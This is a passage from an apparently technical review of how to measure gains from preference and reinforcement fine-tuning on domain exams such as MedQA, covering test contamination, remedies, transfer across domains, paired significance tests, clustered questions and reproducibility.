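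Kocyigit and Yildirim checked whether the contaminated versions had improved in general by also using two tests they had not leaked, GSMPlus (altered GSM8K questions) and HumanEval (another programming test). The extra lead from SFT was almost entirely on the leaked tests. After GRPO, a smaller lead also appeared on the other two. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the leaked items helped both as high-quality training text and as practice with the exact evaluation prompt.

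The prompts may also explain why SFT and GRPO gave different results. The SFT examples used the evaluation prompt, so the clean version could learn that prompt too and catch up, whereas GRPO training used another format. GRPO also reinforces the model's own solutions when they reach the right answer, so it may have strengthened a useful method that the model first met in a leaked solution. The experiment does not separate these explanations. The lead on GSMPlus is fairly weak evidence of broader skill because its questions are edits of the leaked ones, but HumanEval is more independent of them.

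The size of these effects is uncertain. By the formula in the paper, when both versions score near 60% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±3.7 points, so a 2-point lead is well within the margin of error. The repeated pattern across models and tests is more convincing than any single lead. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, which could be large enough to matter.

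Kocyigit and Yildirim did not test DPO, which could plausibly have the same effect by making a model give memorised answers more consistently. MedQA has been public since 2020, so many starting models have probably seen some of it. Running DPO on both versions of these models would test this directly.

### Training on the test questions themselves

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested an extreme case of a leak in the fine-tuning data. They used GRPO to train one model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then gave both models the same test. The benchmarks included HeadQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Spanish healthcare exams, and an appendix adds MedQA.

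| Test and model | Before training | After GRPO on 10% of the training questions | After GRPO on all the training questions | After GRPO on the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadQA, Qwen2.5 3B | 54.96 | 62.45 | 67.96 | 68.57 |
| HeadQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 52.24 | 72.24 | 75.10 | 75.60 |
| MedQA, Qwen2.5 7B | | | 78.60 | 79.00 |
| MedQA, Llama 3 8B | | | 83.02 | 83.53 |

Training on the test questions added only 0.4 to 0.6 points over training on the proper split. The mathematics benchmarks gave similar results, and in three of the six comparisons the model trained on the test questions scored slightly lower.

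Chen and colleagues conclude that held-out test questions no longer measure how well reinforcement learning generalises. More favourably, their results could also mean that whatever the models learned from GRPO carried over almost fully to new questions from the same exam. The models also seem to have memorised very little, since the 3B model still got 31% of the HeadQA questions wrong after up to five passes of training on them.

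Much of the HeadQA gain may not come from learning medicine. Before training, the 7B model scored lower than the 3B model on HeadQA, although it scored higher on all three mathematics tests. Training on a tenth of the questions then raised its score by 20 of the 23 points it eventually gained. A model is unlikely to learn that much medicine from so few questions, and a problem with the prompt or the answer extractor would produce the same pattern. Re-scoring the untrained model's outputs would help to settle this.

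The paper contrasts GRPO with SFT, where training on the test questions made a large difference. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 3B model scored 62.2% before any training, 31.0% after SFT on worked solutions from the training split, and 40.0% after SFT on the test questions. Because SFT lowered the score by 22 points even when it included the test questions, this comparison is a poor guide to how much a leak would help competent SFT.

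Together, the two studies suggest that models memorise few new answers during GRPO, but that GRPO can bring out answers they memorised in pretraining. But the HeadQA result offers little reassurance about test answers leaking into preference pairs, because DPO trains on fixed texts that may contain the correct answer word for word.

### Ways to remove the inflation

A team that suspects the gain is inflated can change the test or estimate the inflation and subtract it. Each remedy depends on an assumption that may be false.

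| Remedy | What it assumes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove flagged questions | The search found the leaks, and the remaining questions are equally hard | The remaining test is easier or harder than the original |
| Paraphrase the questions | New wording defeats memory and leaves the difficulty unchanged | The new wording is less clear, or the model still recognises the question |
| Shuffle or replace the options | The model remembers a letter or a particular set of options | The model remembers the text of the right answer, or the new options change the difficulty |
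| Write new questions | They cover the same material as the old ones | The new set is too small to measure a small gain |
| Add known test items to the training data | The model memorises these items in the same way as accidental leaks | The real leaks are paraphrases, or happened before the team's own training |

Removing leaked questions gives a good estimate of true accuracy if the leaks are random. But suppose 30 of 100 questions leaked, mostly hard ones. The model answers 27 of them correctly, but would have answered only 6 correctly without the leak. It also answers 54 of the other 70 correctly. Its measured accuracy is 81% and its true accuracy is 60%, but removing the leaked questions gives 77%, because the remaining questions are easier.

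Some published estimates of inflation are calculated without measuring the effect of memorisation. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged the 13.8% whose wording and answer both appeared in the results. They estimate that this overlap raised accuracy by 4 points, but they calculated the figure by multiplying accuracy, the flagged share and a constant of 0.4, so it would have been about the same whether or not the models had memorised anything.

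#### Reworded and altered questions

Reddy M and Karmakar also had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions in two ways. One version was a plain paraphrase, and the other replaced important names with indirect descriptions, much as a question about warfarin might refer to the anticoagulant first sold as rat poison. Across six models, average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Accuracy on the indirect versions fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each.

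The study attributes the drops to reliance on familiar wording. However, the indirect version would also be harder for someone who had memorised nothing but did not know the history of warfarin. The study did not apply the same rewording to questions the models cannot have seen, so it cannot separate the effect of memorisation from that of added difficulty. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases, perhaps because it had written them.

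The web search supports the memory explanation less strongly than the paper suggests. Law and ethics belong to the professional and humanities categories, where the search flagged 12.7% and 10.3% of questions, compared with 18.1% in science and technology. With about 17 questions per subject, a drop of 19.8 points is three or four questions per model. The average score on the original questions is 61.5% in one table and 66.0% in another, so the average drop could be 7.0 or 11.5 points.

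Chen and colleagues altered questions more drastically by changing a rule of mathematics. In one problem, the model must define speed as time divided by distance. The GRPO-trained 7B model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. Chen and colleagues describe this as reciting instead of reasoning, and in their examples the model does apply the usual rule. But they report no score on the altered problems for the model without GRPO training, so GRPO may not have caused the drop.

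Scoring both the starting model and the tuned model on the original and reworded questions shows whether the gain survives rewording. Suppose rewording lowers the starting model's score from 60% to 54% and the tuned model's from 65% to 56%. The gain falls from 5 points to 2. A change in difficulty that affects both models equally cannot explain this 3-point drop. The tuned model may have seen the original questions in training, or it may have become more sensitive to wording. Rewording some questions written after both models were trained would help to distinguish these explanations, because neither model can have seen the originals.

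Changing the answer options takes less work but tests less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* found that shuffling the options barely changed accuracy on the law school admission test. This makes it unlikely that the models relied on remembered letters, but they could still have remembered the text of the answers.

The cleanest way to measure a gain is to test both models on questions written after they were trained. Neither model can have memorised these questions, and because both take the same test, the comparison is fair even if the new test is harder than the old one. The gain may still differ if the new questions cover other topics. Some countries publish a new medical exam every year, but one exam usually has too few questions to confirm a gain of 1 or 2 points.

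#### Estimating a correction

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers leak some test items on purpose. The developer adds randomly chosen items to the training data a known number of times and holds others back. After training, it compares how probable the model finds the two groups. From this it can estimate, for every other test question, the probability $p_i$ that the question leaked. A second language model helps to estimate the probability $c_i$ that the trained model would have answered correctly without a leak. If $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

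$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(1-p_i)\,y_i + p_i\,c_i\big]$$

The method uses the model's actual answer when a leak is unlikely and the estimate when a leak is likely. A simpler version gives less weight to questions that probably leaked, instead of removing them entirely.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on pairs of 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether the training data contained benchmark items. They simulated tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them leaked, and compared each corrected score with the clean model's score. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in points.

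| Leaked questions | No correction | Less weight on likely leaks | Combined correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy each | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The combined correction worked very well when random questions had leaked many times, but it made an almost correct score much worse when the leaked questions were easy. The simpler version needs only about ten added items, which can often come from a different benchmark or even from Wikipedia passages. The simulation covers only exact copies, though, and the leaks in preference data are often paraphrases.

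The method is less suited to small gains. If two corrected scores each have an independent error of 1.8 points, the gain between them has an error of about 2.5 points. A team running DPO can usually add items only to its own preference pairs, and doing so would not reveal what the starting model had memorised in pretraining. The method also relies on the probability the model assigns to the test items, and Tao and colleagues found that measures of this kind did little better than guessing after DPO.

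### Do gains carry over to other tasks?

A gain that isn't inflated can still be limited to questions that resemble the training data. Chen and colleagues trained a 7B model with GRPO on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems, then tested it on five groups of 80 problems, ordered by similarity to the training set. The gain was 7.25 points on the most similar group and shrank steadily to a loss of 2.5 points on the least similar. That loss is only two problems, but the steady decline across the groups makes the overall pattern less likely to be due to chance.

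#### Reinforcement learning in law, finance and medicine

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 published models trained with reinforcement learning against the models they started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains each model had been trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other domains.

Results varied widely between models. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their own domains. Two programming models gained 25 and 30 points, largely because their starting models scored 5% or less on MBPP. Without those two, there is no average gain in the training domains (−0.2 points), though the average change is still worse elsewhere (−3.7 points).

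Two of the models specialise in finance. Fin-o1-14B scored below its starting model on finance (65.9% against 69.5%), law (77.6% against 82.0%) and MedQA (68.3% against 82.5%). The smaller Fino1-8B fell from 61.1% to 28.7% on law, although the paper's text gives quite different figures from its table. On PubMedQA, Fino1-8B fell from 32.6% to 12.8%. Both PubMedQA scores are far below the 55.2% a model would get by always answering "yes", so unreadable answers probably account for part of the fall.

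Published models differ in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They used GRPO to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on mathematics, another on code and the third on questions from other subjects.

| Test | Before training | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Trained on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
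| MATH-500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| PubMedQA | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |

The third copy is the most relevant to domain questions. Its reward rose by 71% during training, but its law score did not change and its finance score fell by 10.6 points. Success on the training questions therefore did not indicate improvement in these fields. The MedQA scores are too close to chance to show much about medicine. PubMedQA scores rose for all three copies, including the one trained on code, and a change in how the model presents its answers would explain those gains better than new medical knowledge.

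These results come from RLVR on small models. DPO runs are often shorter, so any harm outside the training domain could be smaller, but the results are a good reason to look for it.

#### Preference training under domain shift

Karouzos and colleagues studied DPO itself, but they measured preferences rather than correct answers. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on Reddit posts and news articles. The scores are win rates, the percentage of cases in which GPT-5-nano preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

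| Training on Reddit summaries | Reddit posts | News articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO with a reward model | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

The untrained model scored 29.0 points higher on Reddit posts than on news, and the difference was 31.8 points after DPO. Karouzos and colleagues see the difference after DPO as a sign that the model specialised too much in Reddit posts, but it was nearly as large before training. Compared with SFT, DPO added 30.3 points on Reddit posts and 22.0 on news, so nearly three quarters of the gain carried over. The difference is much smaller for GRPO only because it improved so little on Reddit posts, and its news score is almost the same as DPO's. A paper on transfer should therefore report the gain in each domain, since the difference between final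 scores can mislead.

The domain of the preference pairs also mattered. When a larger model wrote the preferred summaries, DPO's win rate on news was 62.9% after training on Reddit posts and 78.5% after training on news articles. If the same holds for domain questions, a team would do better to collect pairs from its own field than to rely on good general ones.

In another experiment, closer to question answering, Karouzos and colleagues trained the model on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested it on questions from one about cooking. DPO's win rate on the cooking questions was 61.5%, compared with 60.1% for SFT. The model often answered like an engineer, so they repeated the test with a judge told to penalise answers in the wrong style for the field. DPO's win rate fell to 57.6% and SFT's to 57.1%, which narrowed DPO's lead. A judge without this instruction can therefore make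 a gain seem to transfer better than it does.

Neither forum has an answer key, so these results do not predict how a DPO gain on one medical exam would carry over to another. A team can test this without further training by running its starting model, matched SFT control and tuned model on benchmarks it did not use. For a model tuned on MedQA, MedMCQA is a fairly close test, and questions about clinical notes are a more distant one. Medical pretraining rarely helped with clinical-note questions in the comparisons by Jeong and colleagues. The team needs to test the control too because ordinary SFT can also harm performance on other benchmarks. If the gain appears on MedMCQA but not on the clinical-note questions, the team should claim an improvement on exam questions, not in clinical ability.

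## Is the gain larger than chance would produce?

Even a fair comparison on clean questions can show a gain by luck. The 8-billion-parameter *UltraMedical* model's 0.4-point gain on MedQA came from about five questions, and a different set of questions from the same exam could easily have shown a loss. Its 2.1-point gain on MedMCQA is much harder to attribute to luck. A team can tell such cases apart if it keeps both models' results for each question, but papers on medical models seldom report a significance test. Jeong and colleagues checked the papers behind nine medical models and found none.

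### Sources of variation

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, hypothetical pool of similar questions. A reader usually wants the model's accuracy on the whole pool, and the draw affects the score even if the model always answers a given question the same way. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. A score near 50 has a standard deviation of 5 questions, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

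Scores vary more when the model samples its answers instead of always choosing the most probable token. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports five sampled runs of DPO-trained models on several mathematics tests. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.2 points on one test to 5.7 on another.

Chance also affects training, for example through the order of the data. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DPO using five random seeds averaged 49.8% accuracy on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. By comparison, the standard deviation from sampling 1,319 questions is about 1.4 points for a score near 50%. Hardware and software can also change a score slightly.

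A claim that DPO improves medical accuracy has to account for variation between training runs, because it is about what would happen if another team repeated the training. Someone who is only choosing between two finished models can ignore that variation.

### Pairing the two models' results

An unusually hard set of questions lowers both models' scores, so much of the sampling error cancels in the difference between them. Treating the two scores as independent ignores this and would give a 95% margin of error of ±3.4 points for the difference between the MedQA scores of 73.3% and 73.7%.

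A paired analysis looks at each question instead. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the tuned model answers correctly, $c$ the number that only the comparison model answers correctly, and $n$ the total. The gain is $g = (b-c)/n$, and the share of discordant questions is $d = (b+c)/n$. Each question contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference. The square of that contribution is 1 on every discordant question and 0 on the rest, so its average is $d$ and the variance is $d - g^2$. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the measured gain over repeated draws of questions, is therefore

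$$\text{SE}(g) = \sqrt{\frac{d-g^2}{n}}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = g \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}(g)$$

If the two models disagree on 10% of MedQA questions, the standard error is 0.89 points and the margin of error is ±1.7 points, half the unpaired margin. The interval for the gain then runs from −1.3 to +2.1 points, so DPO may have helped by as much as 2 points or done slight harm.

The 10% discordance is an assumption, because Zhang and colleagues published accuracies but not discordance. There is some evidence for a higher figure. Wang measured paired differences for a very large number of model pairs, mostly on mathematics and programming, and found that the variance of these differences is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the models' accuracy. For two models near 74%, that implies about 19% discordance. A DPO model and the SFT model it came from should agree more often than two unrelated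 models, so 10% to 20% is a reasonable range. At 20%, the margin on MedQA is ±2.5 points.

Readers would not need to guess if papers reported $b$ and $c$ next to the two accuracies.

### McNemar's test and the bootstrap

McNemar's test uses only the discordant questions. If the two models are equally good, each of these questions is as likely to favour one model as the other, like a coin toss. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, sets out the exact version. In the notation used here,

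$$p = 2\,P\big(X \ge \max(b,c)\big), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}\big(b+c,\ \tfrac12\big)$$

with $p$ capped at 1. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if neither model is better.

The p-value for the medical genetics result in *UltraMedical* depends on how many answers DPO corrected and how many it spoiled, which can't be worked out from the published scores. With medical data alone, DPO raised the score from 78 to 88 on 100 questions, so $b - c$ is 10. The p-value is about 0.04 if DPO corrected 15 answers and spoiled 5, and about 0.10 if it corrected 20 and spoiled 10. It could be as low as 0.002, if DPO spoiled nothing, or as high as 0.12, if DPO corrected all 22 of the SFT model's mistakes and spoiled 12 other answers.

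Rahman and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare their DPO model with other groups' models, but did not report a test against their own SFT model, the comparison that isolates DPO's effect. If the SFT and DPO models disagreed on 20% of questions, only the MMLU gain, of the four benchmarks, would exceed its margin of error (2.7 points against ±2.0). Their table also gives a standard deviation over three seeds for each score, but on MedMCQA this is 0.6 points for all nine models. Standard deviations from three runs normally differ a good deal, so these figures may not measure variation between runs.

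The bootstrap estimates an interval by simulation. The program draws $n$ questions at random from the $n$ in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps both models' results on each question paired. It calculates the gain on this new set, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the gains as the interval. Jeong and colleagues used this method to compare medical and general models. For a plain difference in accuracy on a large test, it gives nearly the same answer as the formula. It is more useful for F1 scores and for averages over several tests, where the formula is awkward to apply. Like McNemar's test, it does not account for how the results might differ if the model were trained again.

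### UltraMedical test by test

The table applies the paired formula to the 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical data alone. The two margins correspond to SFT and DPO disagreeing on an assumed 10% or 20% of questions.

| Test | Questions | Gain (points) | Extra correct answers | 95% margin, 10% discordant | 95% margin, 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | +0.4 | 5 | ±1.7 | ±2.5 |
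| MedMCQA | 4,183 | +2.1 | 88 | ±1.0 | ±1.4 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | +1.2 | 6 | ±2.8 | ±3.9 |
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | −2.7 | −7 | ±3.8 | ±5.4 |
| Medical genetics | 100 | +10.0 | 10 | ±5.9 | ±8.5 |
| Anatomy | 135 | +1.5 | 2 | ±5.3 | ±7.5 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 0.0 | 0 | ±3.8 | ±5.3 |
| College biology | 144 | +1.4 | 2 | ±5.2 | ±7.3 |
| College medicine | 173 | −1.2 | −2 | ±4.7 | ±6.7 |

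Only the gains on MedMCQA and medical genetics exceed their margins, and the evidence for MedMCQA is far stronger. If the SFT and DPO models' correct answers were independent, exactly one model would be correct on about 47% of MedMCQA questions. The interval for the gain would still just exclude zero, so this conclusion does not depend on the assumed discordance. The version trained on mixed data gained 1.6 points on the same test, and Zhang and colleagues report gains of 1.8 points with KTO on both data mixes.

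The genetics gain is less convincing because it is the largest of nine. If DPO had no effect, nine independent tests would still have about a 37% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0056. Genetics would pass only with a split of 10 to 0, while MedMCQA would pass at either level of discordance in the table. KTO also gained 9 points on genetics with medical data alone, but this is weak confirmation because both methods started from the same SFT model. If that model scored low by chance on these 100 questions, both gains are inflated. The SFT model trained on mixed data scored 83 on the same questions, and DPO improved that score by only 1 point.

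Genetics still supplies 1.1 of the 1.4 points in the published average (10 points divided by nine tests). The standard error of an equally weighted average of $m$ tests is

$$\text{SE}(\bar g) = \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\text{SE}(g_k)^2}$$

With discordant questions split 15 to 5 on genetics and making up 10% of questions elsewhere, the margin of error is ±1.5 points, slightly more than the gain. Genetics accounts for nearly 40% of the variance but only 1.4% of the questions.

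Weighting each test by its number of questions gives a similar average gain of 1.5 points. The DPO model has a net 104 more correct answers out of 7,045, and 88 of the 104 come from MedMCQA. The margin falls to ±0.7 points at 10% discordance and ±1.0 at 20%. With mixed data, the weighted gain is 1.4 points, and about 67 of the 96 extra correct answers come from MedMCQA. So DPO very probably improved this model's answers to the Indian entrance exam questions in MedMCQA, but the other eight tests are too small or too inconsistent to show much.

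At 70 billion parameters, the 3.1-point gain on MedQA is also larger than chance in the selection of questions would easily produce. But the gain was only 0.3 points when the same experiment used mixed data, so the larger gain may depend on the data or on the particular training run.

### Questions that share a source

All the calculations so far assume that the questions are independent. FinQA has several questions about one earnings report, and a set of clinical questions may have several about one patient. A model that misreads the report or the notes may get all of them wrong. The usual measure of the damage is the design effect,

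$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of questions per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same source. The standard error grows by the square root of this number. If FinQA had three questions per report and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 1.4. Its 1,147 test questions would then be worth about 820 independent ones, and the margin would be 18% wider.

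Scores can vary much more when questions share a source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of a school problem from one template. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points on ten versions each of ten templates. With ten templates, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score just 51% of the time. The source mattered less on SWE-bench, a programming test, where taking 40 tasks from two code repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Miller found that allowing for shared passages or translations made standard errors 1.1 to 3 times as large on three language tests.

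For a gain, a team can add up the differences within each source before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{sources}}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{source}}(D_i - g)\Big)^2}$$

Here $D_i$ is +1, 0 or −1 as before. A difficult report lowers both models' scores, and pairing removes this shared effect, so clustering may matter less for a gain than for a single score. The figures from Qiu and Miller are for single scores, so they probably overstate the problem for a comparison between SFT and DPO.

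A bootstrap can handle clusters by drawing whole reports or patients instead of single questions, but this fails when there are few clusters. In Qiu's test with ten templates, the bootstrap interval contained the true score 85% of the time instead of 95%. With tasks from a single repository, it never contained the true score. Qiu solves this by estimating $\rho$ from earlier results on other questions or models and using it to widen the interval.

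The ordinary form of McNemar's test does not adjust for correlation between questions. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) applies it to 1,664 combinations of patient and question. If a model's results on the same patient's records tend to be correlated, the p-values will be too small. The same problem arises if a team rotates the answer options and counts each rotation as a separate question. The team should first average the results across each question's rotations.

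### Repeated answers and repeated training

A team cannot make an existing exam longer, but it can collect more answers to each question and train more than once. Miller's formula separates the variation due to questions from the variation due to sampled answers. With a term added for training runs, the variance of the gain is roughly

$$\text{SE}(g)^2 \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{K_S} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{K_T}\right) + \frac{\tau^2}{R}$$

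- $\omega^2$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' chances of answering correctly.
- $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$ are the average variances of the comparison and tuned models' sampled answers to a given question.
- $K_S$ and $K_T$ are the numbers of answers per question.
- $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the gain between training runs, and $R$ is the number of runs.

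With one answer per question, the part in brackets equals $d - g^2$. More answers per question reduce the last two terms in the brackets but do not change $\omega^2$. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest gain the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang found that sampling usually adds more variation to a paired comparison than the questions do, at least at ordinary sampling settings, so repeated answers are often worth collecting.

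Miller advises against making the model's answers less random just to reduce noise, because this can change its accuracy and make results vary more between questions. How answers are sampled and combined is especially important for DPO, whose lead over SFT in *UltraMedical* disappeared under a majority vote. The same training can therefore show different gains depending on whether a team measures average accuracy over ten sampled answers, accuracy of the most probable answer or accuracy by majority vote. The team should choose its measure before looking at the results.

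Collecting more answers does not reduce $\tau$, the standard deviation of the gain between training runs. If $\tau$ is 1 point, and the questions and answers together give a standard error of 0.89 points, as on MedQA, the margin for the method's average gain is ±2.6 points with one training run and ±1.9 with five.

Comparing runs works best when each DPO run has an SFT run with the same seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains models to describe a language model's internal states, does this with five seeds. DPO raised one quality score by an average of 0.089, with a standard deviation of only 0.010. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares two forms of reinforcement learning and reports gains of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points across three seeds. The 95% interval for the average gain is wide, from 1.64 to 4.65, because three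 runs give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary. The interval also treats the 14 benchmarks as fixed, so it excludes variation from the choice of questions. Neither study measures accuracy on domain exams, but the same method would apply.

Training runs with different seeds can be identical. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, 12 of 20 DPO variants each finished with exactly the same loss under all five seeds. A team should check that its seeds change the order of the data.

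### Reporting the best of several variants

Suppose a team trains nine equally good variants of DPO and reports only the best score. If the errors in their scores were independent, the best score would on average be about 1.5 standard errors above that variant's true accuracy. The standard error of a single MedQA score near 74% is 1.2 points, so the variant would appear about 1.8 points better than it is.

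The variants answer the same questions, which makes this less severe. An easy set of questions raises all nine scores together and has no effect on which variant wins. Only the part of the error that belongs to each variant separately can do that. When two variants are equally good, the difference between their scores has a variance of $d/n$ and contains two such parts, so each has a variance of $d/2n$. The expected inflation of the winner's gain is therefore

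$$\text{inflation} \approx e_m\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

where $d$ is the discordance between two variants and $e_m$ is the average maximum of $m$ independent draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.49 for nine variants and 1.63 for twelve. With 10% discordance on MedQA, the best of nine gains about 0.9 points by luck, half as much as with independent errors but still more than twice the gain in *UltraMedical*.

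Zhang and colleagues tried three learning rates and four values of β, for up to twelve settings, and do not say which questions they used to choose among them. If all twelve were equally good and they chose by test score, selection would add about 1.0 point to the MedQA score and 0.8 to the nine-test average. The real figure could be zero if they used separate questions, and is likely to be smaller if some settings were clearly worse than others.

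Choosing among checkpoints of one training run causes the same inflation, but usually less of it, because neighbouring checkpoints give mostly the same answers. Choosing on validation questions and running the test once prevents the inflation in both cases.

The answers to MedMCQA's official test set are not public, so Zhang and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues and many others test on the 4,183 validation questions. A team that also chooses its settings on those questions has no independent test to measure its gain. Jeong and colleagues avoided this problem by setting aside a random fifth of the training questions for validation.

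A paper whose purpose is to compare variants needs a stricter significance threshold. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compares 19 variants with ordinary DPO on GSM8K. The best variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO with a p-value of 0.013, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. This result does not show that the two methods perform equally well. The paper states that its five seeds are enough to detect a 1-point difference 80% of the time, but the standard error of the difference between ORPO and DPO is about 1 point, so the experiment would usually miss a difference of that size.

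Holm's correction, which the Finnish health-records study uses, is a little less strict than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same protection against false alarms and misses fewer real differences.

### Questions needed to detect a small gain

A team can work out before training whether a benchmark is large enough. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With one answer per question, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

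$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{d-g^2}{g^2}$$

| Discordant questions | 1-point gain | 2-point gain | 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 150 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 620 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. At 10% discordance, the smallest gain that can be reliably detected is about 2.5 points on MedQA, 1.4 on MedMCQA's validation set and 4.0 on PubMedQA. The typical gain from DPO in the medical studies is therefore at or below all three thresholds.

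If the true gain from DPO on MedQA is 1 point, a single test has only about a 20% chance of finding a significant gain. Any significant result will overstate the true gain, because a measured gain has to exceed 1.7 points to be significant. If journals and conferences favour significant results, the published gains on small benchmarks will be too large even when every team measures correctly.

Combining several benchmarks is the easiest way to get more questions. It also broadens the research question to whether DPO helps on medical exams in general. The team should fix the list of tests and their weights in advance.

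### Disagreements about error bars

Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends reporting a standard error and the number of questions with every score, and comparing models question by question. His calculations rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, agree that evaluations need error bars but object to using the theorem to calculate them for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

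Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and on shorter tests they did so less often. On a real test of 20 questions, some intervals extended past 100%, and some had zero width because the model got every question right. For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which uses a different formula that works well on small samples, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For paired comparisons and clustered questions, they recommend Bayesian models because the simpler methods they tested gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples.

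Both papers discourage the bootstrap. Miller considers it unnecessary when the formulas apply, while Bowyer and colleagues found its intervals too narrow on small tests. In the examples, Miller treats a large benchmark made up of small parts as one sample, with an adjustment for clusters. Bowyer and colleagues argue that subjects within a benchmark are too different to count as one sample, so each needs its own interval, calculated with small-sample methods.

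For most domain exams, the choice of interval formula makes little difference. The DPO model's 88% on medical genetics has an ordinary interval of 81.6% to 94.4% and a Wilson interval of 80.2% to 93.0%, and on MedQA the two are nearly identical. For a gain on a subject with 100 or 200 questions, the exact McNemar test is a safe choice because it does not rely on a normal approximation. Ignoring sources shared between questions is a much larger error. It reduced the coverage of a 95% interval to 51% in Qiu's experiment, compared with 92.5% for the ordinary formula on 100 independent questions.

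## What does another team need to reproduce the gain?

Error bars show how far chance could move a gain if the question set, the prompt and the software stay the same. A second team can easily change one of these accidentally. In one study of mathematics models, changing only the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. The second team can rule out such differences only if the first team published enough detail.

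### Levels of reproduction

A second team can check the scoring, the evaluation or the training.

| Check | What it can reveal | What the first team must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Re-score the saved outputs | Misread answers, wrong keys, a lenient judge | Every output with its question number, the answer key, the scoring code |
| Re-run the evaluation on released weights | Effects of the prompt, sampling settings, token limit, hardware and software | Weights of both models in the comparison, prompts, chat templates, settings, software versions |
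| Repeat the training | A lucky training run, or a step that the paper left out | Exact starting model, preference pairs, training code, settings, seeds |

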